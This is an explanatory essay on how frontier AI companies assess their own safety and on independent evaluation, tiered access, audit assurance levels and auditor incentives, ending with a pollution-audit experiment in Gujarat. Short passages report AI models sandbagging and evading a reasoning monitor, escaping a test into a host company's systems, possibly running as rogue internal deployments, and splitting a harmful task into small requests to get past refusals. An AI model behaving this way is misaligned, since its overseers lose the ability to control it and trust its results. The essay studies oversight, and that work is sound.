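# Independent evaluation, tiered access and public audit of frontier AI companies

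## How AI companies judge their own safety, and the three alternatives

Independent evaluation, tiered access and public audit are three ways to oversee the companies that build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Each mostly decides for itself what counts as safe, what to test and how much to disclose. California and the European Union have begun to set legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) describes how its practices correspond to them, but the company that built a model still largely decides whether to release it.

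AI companies judge their own safety mainly through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. A system card is published with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example of how the two work, because Astra was the first of its models that OpenAI gave the highest danger rating in its framework.

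### One release, from framework to system card

AI companies start judging their safety long before there is a model to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at "Critical" brings a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. For instance, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

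OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. These rules are public, but outsiders cannot see the full threat models behind them or any stricter thresholds the company considered and dropped.

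Next the company picks the tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign, and adds slower "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts, when it wants more evidence. The selection changes over time. To check whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two of its three older tests and added three that it considered more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests in the new set, and gives the retired tests' results one last time. Outsiders mostly cannot see the questions. For example, OpenAI has kept one set of 60 questions on laboratory know-how unpublished, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. This keeps the test useful but prevents outside biologists from judging the quality of the questions.

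Choices made in running a test can also decide its result. Astra scored 63.33% on those 60 questions, below the warning mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, so as not to underestimate the model, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI took the cautious reading here and kept Astra at High in biology. Readers know about this choice only because the company published both scores. They cannot inspect the transcripts or tell how hard the staff tried to draw out what the model could do. Mistakes can also affect results. On September 22, nineteen days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original runs.

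At OpenAI, the reports then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, which makes a recommendation on whether the results are acceptable. Senior management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified which safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI would both write that standard and judge whether it had met it.

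OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. It also reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the August finding.

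The evidence for "sufficient" included a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say in the post what refusal rate would have been too low. Outsiders also cannot read what the Safety Advisory Group received or learn whether any member objected, and even employees are promised only a summary, on request. It can also be hard to find out who does the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

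Finally, OpenAI reserved the right in its framework to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety, and it brings in outside testers only where it judges that a release warrants them. It did publish unfavourable results in Astra's card. When its staff told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one test. The same monitor had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if the model tried it. The card also includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Astra has abilities which could help it evade monitoring, along with the institute's warning that it had little time and could not complete part of its testing. Readers still have no way to know whether OpenAI left out other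 findings.

Anthropic does much the same. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats the company's own verdict that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also writes its own reports on the catastrophic risks of its systems, and it redacted an appendix of the first one it published under the current version of its safety framework.

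### The case against self-assessment, and the case for it

Critics' first objection is a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company deciding when its own system is too risky to sell is also competing on capability, speed and market share. The paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to keep a launch date. It also warns of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. These problems can arise without anyone lying, because testing a frontier model involves dozens of judgement calls like the one about refusals, and a team that wants to ship may settle most of them in the same direction without noticing.

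The other complaint is that a company knows how it trained and tested its model, while customers, insurers and legislators know only what it tells them. Brundage and colleagues argue that the market therefore gives companies little reason to be careful, because buyers cannot tell a company that pays for real safety work from a careless one that makes similar claims while spending much less.

The companies have a serious case for testing their own models. The people who built a model know its quirks and have the deepest access to it, including special versions with the refusals removed. OpenAI accordingly describes outside testing as a supplement to its own. It also argued in its framework that frequent releases call for automated tests that keep pace with them. The institute's unfinished work on Astra suggests that outsiders find it hard to keep up, although OpenAI set the release date. Companies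 also have trade secrets to protect, and some details are dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that danger. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats so that nobody can use them as a guide.

These are good reasons for companies to test their own models and keep some of the results confidential, but weaker reasons for having no second opinion. Expertise and speed explain why the company should test first. The worry about secrets applies to publication, and an outsider bound by a confidentiality agreement can examine unpublished material, as financial auditors routinely do. There is also some evidence that second opinions help. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. Astra's history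 can support either side. OpenAI delayed its own product and held back its largest training run until August 28, at real cost, but it also decided by itself when the delay had gone on long enough.

The companies' position moved in 2026. In October, OpenAI backed stronger public institutions that would test models before release and support independent assessments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In November, it let in staff from four outside research organisations, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) responded that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. The current dispute is therefore less about whether to let outsiders in than about the terms of their access.

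### Evaluation, verification and audit

People often use these three words interchangeably. The definitions here follow Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI's claim that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests illustrates how the three words differ.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or describes the properties of a model or the organisation that builds it. An outside evaluator might write new jailbreaks, try them on Astra and report how often it refuses. Whether the refusal rate was 70% or 99%, it would not show that OpenAI had misreported anything, because the evaluator used different questions from OpenAI's.

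Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. A verifier would ask for OpenAI's own test set and logs, confirm that the staff had run the tests on the version of Astra that customers received, and recount the refusals. If the refusal rate came to 91.5%, the verifier would confirm the claim, even if the test set was far too easy.

An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified outsider, of a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. It can include both of the other activities. An auditor would count the refusals again, check whether the test set resembles what real attackers do, and find out who approved the release and on what evidence. The auditor would then judge whether the company had complied with the framework, a law or some other published rule. Without a standard, an auditor can only describe what the company did, not judge whether it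 passed. Two audits of the same claim may deserve different degrees of trust, which specialists express as an assurance level.

### Three alternatives to company control

Independent evaluation, which here includes verification and confidential audits, checks whether a company's claims are true. Companies could help readers judge those claims by publishing more, but disclosure alone cannot settle whether they are true. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the riskiest systems may never be released outside the company. Where the details are hazardous, publishing them in full would be a mistake.

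Because a model can hide underperformance, as Astra did, a company might publish every score it has without knowing whether those scores reflect the model's full ability. Outsiders face the same problem, and involving them does not guarantee that the public hears everything. METR, a research organisation that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting, obtained confidential information from several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and those companies approved which parts of it METR could disclose.

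Under tiered access, a company gives different groups of users different models, features or release dates, according to risk and trust. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is available only to vetted people and organisations. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Open-weight models are at the opposite extreme, since anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Once a company has released the weights, it cannot take them back or cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous.

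Public audit concerns whom the company answers to. The term covers audits done by or for the public, and audits whose findings are published in a form outsiders can check. When a company judges its own safety, the safety team answers to management, and management answers to the board. A confidential audit can leave this arrangement unchanged, because the company can read a damning report and ignore it. The findings are harder to ignore if customers can read them and a regulator or court can act on them.

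### Safety, openness and competition

Every design choice in such a regime can be judged by how it affects three aims. Safety means fewer and smaller harms, whether from people misusing a model or from the model's own behaviour. Openness is how much people outside the company can see, study and use the technology. Competition means that newcomers can enter the market and that a company does not lose business by being careful.

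Safety and openness conflict when the details of a test are hazardous. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would let independent scientists check the finding, but it would also give attackers instructions.

Safety and competition can conflict when a safeguard restricts potential rivals. In addition to safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic built safeguards into Fable 5 that concern the development of frontier language models. These may reduce risk, but they can also hinder a customer who is trying to build a competing model. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, calls them the "damaging part" of the company's safety story.

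Openness usually helps competition, since small firms benefit from whatever the leaders publish, but disclosing trade secrets can reduce it. If every developer had to publish its training methods, the public would learn a good deal, but a start-up whose only advantage was a new method would lose that advantage to larger rivals with the money to copy it.

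## Choosing what an outside audit should examine

An audit can be accurate and still mislead people if the auditor looked at the wrong thing. Whoever commissions one has to decide early what it will cover, because the meaning of a clean result depends on that choice. The main candidates are the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the company's information security, its compliance with its own safety framework, and how its leaders make decisions.

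### What a clean result shows

Capability tests check whether a model could, for instance, write working attacks on software. If auditors find no such ability, they can report only that they didn't find it with the methods and time they had. A more skilled tester might have found it, or the model might have hidden it, as Astra did when OpenAI's staff told it to underperform. A test can also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

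A clean result in a safeguards test means that a particular group of testers failed to get past the safeguards in the time they had. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

Information security needs its own examination, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters. Auditors can bring in penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. If the testers fail, the weights are probably safe from thieves of similar skill, though the model may still help a paying customer do harm.

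An audit that finds a company followed its own framework doesn't establish that the risk is low. A company can keep every promise in a weak framework and still run a serious risk. Risk can also be low even when a company's models have crossed a threshold it set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

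To examine decision-making, auditors read release checklists and records of who raised concerns, and they interview staff to learn whether people follow the written procedure. This could reveal, for example, that management overruled the safety team. But a careful committee can still approve a dangerous model if it relies on poor tests. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) for examining both process and outcomes, because each is an incomplete signal of quality. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing, neither of which is a frontier model.

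Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole. Their proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. An auditor who works only from the law may cover less, because by their reading California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act do not include emotional dependence and similar harms.

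Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to combining so many tasks in one job. He distinguishes generating facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing evidence, for example by judging whether a company's tests support its conclusion. The two tasks need different skills, and he sees little benefit in having penetration testers work for the organisation that makes the overall judgement. Brundage and colleagues partly address this objection by letting a lead auditor hire specialists.

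Buck also asks whether an audit should examine today's risk or the company's preparedness for later risks. Today's risk is easier to assess, but he expects it to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes severe. Judging preparedness could give earlier warning, but the auditor would have to make contentious assumptions about the future.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors have more access, so they have to take less on trust. With black-box access, they see only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers all the internals, including the weights.

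| Level and duration | Access | Methods | What auditors take on trust | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus its written reasoning; filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; short attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Possible already |
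| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; safety documents | Repeating some of the company's tests; long attacks on safeguards; searching for deliberate underperformance; interviews across departments | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
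| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; any relevant process, decision or member of staff | Continuous automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Checking hardware for tampering; unannounced inspections; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has a completely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

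At AAL-1, auditors can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they have a good chance of catching sloppy work or a company that reported only its best results.

Auditors at these two levels look for errors more than fraud. A company that wanted to hide a training run from an AAL-2 auditor could probably do so. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

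Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if, at some point in the past year, it had a system within three months of the state of the art.

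Only AAL-1 was practical when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) described that level as similar to the outside testing AI companies already used. Nobody appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2 since then. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentioned plans for pilot audits at the institute, which he founded to promote frontier AI auditing, but no results seem to be public.

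The closest candidate is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That roughly fits AAL-2 in duration and access, but the scope was narrower. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also involve long attacks on safeguards and a check that customers receive the model the auditors tested. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take more on trust than METR did.

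### Four ways to draw the wrong conclusion

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, as if it represented the whole. The auditor's finding may be correct even though readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. The paper describes four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. An auditor who tested only Claude Fable 5.1 would learn little about Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Some models are never released, so an auditor who looked only at public products could miss the risks they pose inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside such companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which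 agents run without human knowledge or permission.

Configuration drift occurs when the system around the model changes. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that has a strict filter and no web access. A month later, the company relaxes the filter and adds web search. The model is the same, but the audit no longer describes the current product. Other changes can be harder to spot, such as when the company sends some users' requests to a different model at busy times.

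Components that seem safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks for one in a chat, but the same model might be used in an agent that breaks a large job into small tasks, such as listing the computers on a network, writing a login script and copying files. Each request looks harmless by itself, so the model may complete them all. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

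The fourth error is to assume that a company with a secure product also protects its secrets. The company may check customers' identities, limit how much they use the model and watch for abuse, yet poorly defend the servers that store the weights. A thief who broke into those servers could bypass all of the product's protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

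Auditing the whole company should reduce these errors, but it costs more and requires the company to show auditors much more of its work. Two other proposals are less demanding.

### Compliance reviews and the industry's categories

Homewood and colleagues propose in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that an outsider check whether a company is following its own safety framework. They argue that these reviews would make companies more likely to comply and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are extra cost, possible leaks of sensitive information and damage to the company's reputation, though they think practices from other industries could reduce them.

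"Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" leaves companies to decide who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when to hold the review. It offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each question, so a company could start with a light review and expand it later.

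A compliance review can cover many models at once, which helps prevent portfolio blindness. But it inherits any gaps in the company's framework. If the framework does not mention models that only the company's own staff use, the reviewer has no promise to check those models against.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. One purpose is confirmation, in which outsiders check the company's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the argument from the results to the decision to release. METR (2026) followed the argument in this way when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6.

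An audit that checks a company's own claims can be quite tough on the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This finding does not imply that the risk was high.

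Robustness means that outsiders use their own methods. They may design new tests or attack the safeguards as a criminal would, so they are more likely to find dangers the company never thought of. According to the Frontier Model Forum, however, outsiders' methods vary in quality, and few people have both the necessary knowledge of AI and expertise in a field such as biology.

With supplementation, outside experts help the company do its own testing. For example, biosecurity specialists might design an evaluation because the company's staff lack the knowledge. This can improve the tests a good deal, but it should reassure the public less than the other two, because the experts are contributing to the company's assessment rather than checking it.

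These categories are compatible with the assurance levels. Auditors could rerun a company's tests in a few weeks and accept its account of how it ran them, or spend months checking the logs as well. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do or are considering. For anyone outside the company, the main weakness of this approach is that it lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look.

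### An example: safeguards against biological misuse

Suppose a company claims that its safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. It has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters that block harmful questions and answers, and assigned staff to ban suspicious users.

At AAL-1, an auditor would spend perhaps a month on one system and would:

- ask the model private biology questions with the filters off, to learn how dangerous it would be without them
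- have a few specialists try to get past the refusals and filters
- read an overview of the safeguards and the company's written statements about training
- ask key staff who can approve a release, and compare their answers with the company's documents

If all this went well, the auditor could report that in four weeks the specialists got no meaningful help with a biological weapon from the versions they tested. But the auditor would have only the company's word that its staff act on warnings about suspicious users, and all four abstraction errors would remain possible.

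An AAL-2 auditor would take several months and would also:

- repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and look for unfavourable results that it left out
- remove the safeguards one at a time to see how much each contributes
- have biosafety specialists attack the system for longer, including when it works as an agent with other software
- use information about the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance
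- check logs and records of past incidents to see whether staff really banned suspicious users
- read the company's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, and check the evidence for most of its claims
- confirm that managers followed the release procedure, and that customers receive the model the auditor tested

This auditor could say much more about whether the safeguards work in practice. The auditor, not the company, could also decide how to count refusals.

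Several errors would still be possible. The company might have given one pharmaceutical customer a version with looser filters, which the auditor did not sample. It might change a filter after the audit, or a user might combine the model with software that nobody tested. The auditor might have checked the product's security without examining where the company stores the model's weights. A company determined to deceive the auditor could hide an entire system.

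The experts could also be wrong about what makes biological weapons hard to build. If the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory work, a test of textbook knowledge will reveal little about it. Neither auditor can judge whether the safeguards are "adequate" until someone defines that term.

### The problem of vague frameworks

One objection to auditing companies against their own frameworks is that it rewards vagueness. One company might promise "appropriate" filters while its rival promises to stop 99% of a published set of attacks. If both stop 97%, only the rival fails its audit, and its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next time.

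*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. As it puts the law into effect, the state must still decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be.

The usual reply is that outside standards have to come first. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them, but concede that there is not yet a generally accepted set of audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. They would have auditors draw on laws, international standards and good industry practice as well as the company's promises, so that a company could not pass by promising very little.

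Standards are also missing at the federal level. A White House accord of September 29, 2026 called for AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable finding on a few safeguards for approval of the whole system. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the example above suggests that her warning is right.

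Ziosi and colleagues argue that governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A standard based on the attacks known today, for example, could be out of date within months.

The objection is a strong reason not to issue a single pass or fail based on a company's own framework, but a weaker reason to postpone audits until the standards are finished. An auditor can report separately on whether the company kept its promises and whether those promises were precise enough to test. Auditing against a company's framework can also be useful when the framework is specific. For example, METR could question whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold because Anthropic had committed to one.

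### When a finding expires

An audit finding stops being reliable when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safeguard settings and how customers access it. If any of these changes significantly, the certificate should lose its status or drop to a lower one until an auditor has looked again.

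How often auditors should return depends on what they examined. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident should prompt a separate review. They recommend continuous automated monitoring for things that can change at any time, such as the settings of a live product. In the biological example, the company would need a new check as soon as it replaced a filter or connected the model to laboratory equipment, while the auditor's findings about its release committee might remain valid until the next annual review.

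There is no agreement on how much a system must change before its audit certificate stops being valid. If every small update cancelled the certificate, companies that update constantly would rarely hold a valid one. But auditors would miss configuration drift if only a new model required a new certificate.

A finding can also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, after Anthropic had released newer ones. The assessment period for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* ended on March 16, and METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

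Some auditors retest on a fixed schedule. Desai, for example, describes a new service for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. A schedule ensures that someone looks again, but a company can change a filter in an afternoon, and only continuous monitoring would catch that quickly. Even at AAL-2, auditors do a limited amount of continuous monitoring.

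## Choosing and paying the auditor

Whoever commissions an audit has to decide who will do it and who will pay. These decisions are connected because an auditor who depends on the client for income or access may not report everything they find. The main candidates for the auditor are government institutes, non-profit evaluators, commercial auditors and rival AI laboratories.

### The candidates

Government institutes don't need the company's money, and they can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. They vary widely in size. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at substantially less. Governments also struggle to recruit top engineers, which Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes as a widely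 recognised obstacle to regulating AI.

The other weakness of government institutes is politics. A US executive order of October 2023 required the national standards agency to write guidelines for testing AI models, and the next administration rescinded the order in January 2025. A government might also be lenient with a company it sees as a national champion.

Non-profit evaluators have some of the deepest expertise outside the companies, but they are small and specialised. For example, Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI systems, and SecureBio on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff, and that all the non-profits and government institutes doing this work had a few hundred in total.

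These organisations care about safety and their reputations, but they also need companies to keep letting them in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her that they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Charitable funding doesn't solve this problem, since an evaluator who takes no fee can still lose access. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against regulation.

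METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic still let METR's staff in later in the year. This is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company without losing access, but one case cannot show what other evaluators have left out.

Commercial auditors include accounting firms, law firms and companies that test computer security. They have staff, experience with confidential material and established methods for checking whether an organisation follows its own procedures. They know less about AI, though they can buy that knowledge. In 2024, for example, the accounting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Anthropic had hired the year before to study whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. Commercial auditors want repeat business, so if they fail, it will likely be by writing reports that look thorough but avoid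 questions the client would find awkward.

Rival laboratories know the most about frontier models and have the tools to test them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But a rival could be too harsh because it gains if a competitor's launch is delayed, or too lenient because the competitor may soon test its model in return. Readers would have trouble telling which. The rival might also learn trade secrets. Rivals are better suited to contributing tests and attack methods than to giving the verdict.

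The same difficulty affects individuals, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for the companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and would have the rest of the team disclose theirs. Someone who left the company recently could still do a narrow technical task under another person's direction.

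### Why paying the auditor causes trouble

AI evaluators currently rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies for funding. Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. This is the normal arrangement in financial auditing and many other industries.

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor charges an AI company $1 million a year, makes a $300,000 profit on it, and expects to keep the client for five more years. This year it discovers that the company's safeguards don't work. If it reports this and the company goes elsewhere, the auditor loses $1.5 million in profit (5 × $300,000). If it passes the company anyway, there is a 5% chance that somebody will find out, which would cost the auditor $10 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is therefore $500,000 (5% of $10 million), which leaves the auditor $1 million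 better off keeping quiet.

An auditor does better by being honest only if the chance that a lie is exposed, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the profit it would lose by telling the truth. If the chance of exposure rose to 20%, the expected penalty would be $2 million, which is enough to make honesty the better choice. Another solution is to stop the client from dismissing the auditor. The auditor would then lose no profit by being honest, and even a 5% chance of exposure would be enough. Raising the fine has a limited effect, because a small auditor would go bankrupt long before it had paid $100 million.

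Even an honest auditor who hopes for another contract may settle close calls in the client's favour without noticing, just as a company's own safety team may. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but they recognise that this isn't enough if getting the next contract still depends on it.

Audit fees may also be only part of what a company pays its auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, after Andersen had approved years of misleading accounts. A rule that covered only audit fees would have missed more than half of the income that gave Andersen a reason to please Enron.

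Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

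Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The system was strict on paper: auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

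Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that gave a figure said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen at random. The other half carried on as before. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

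- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
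- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Auditors also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

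The four changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

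About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules than at those under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

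The dirtiest plants probably cut their pollution most because the regulator was most likely to act against them if an auditor reported honestly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It made these threats less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit.

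Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but this rests on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

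### How far the experiment applies to AI

The experiment shows that auditors who misreport under one set of rules can become much more honest under another. The same is probably true of auditors of AI companies, but the rules that improved honesty would be harder to reproduce there.

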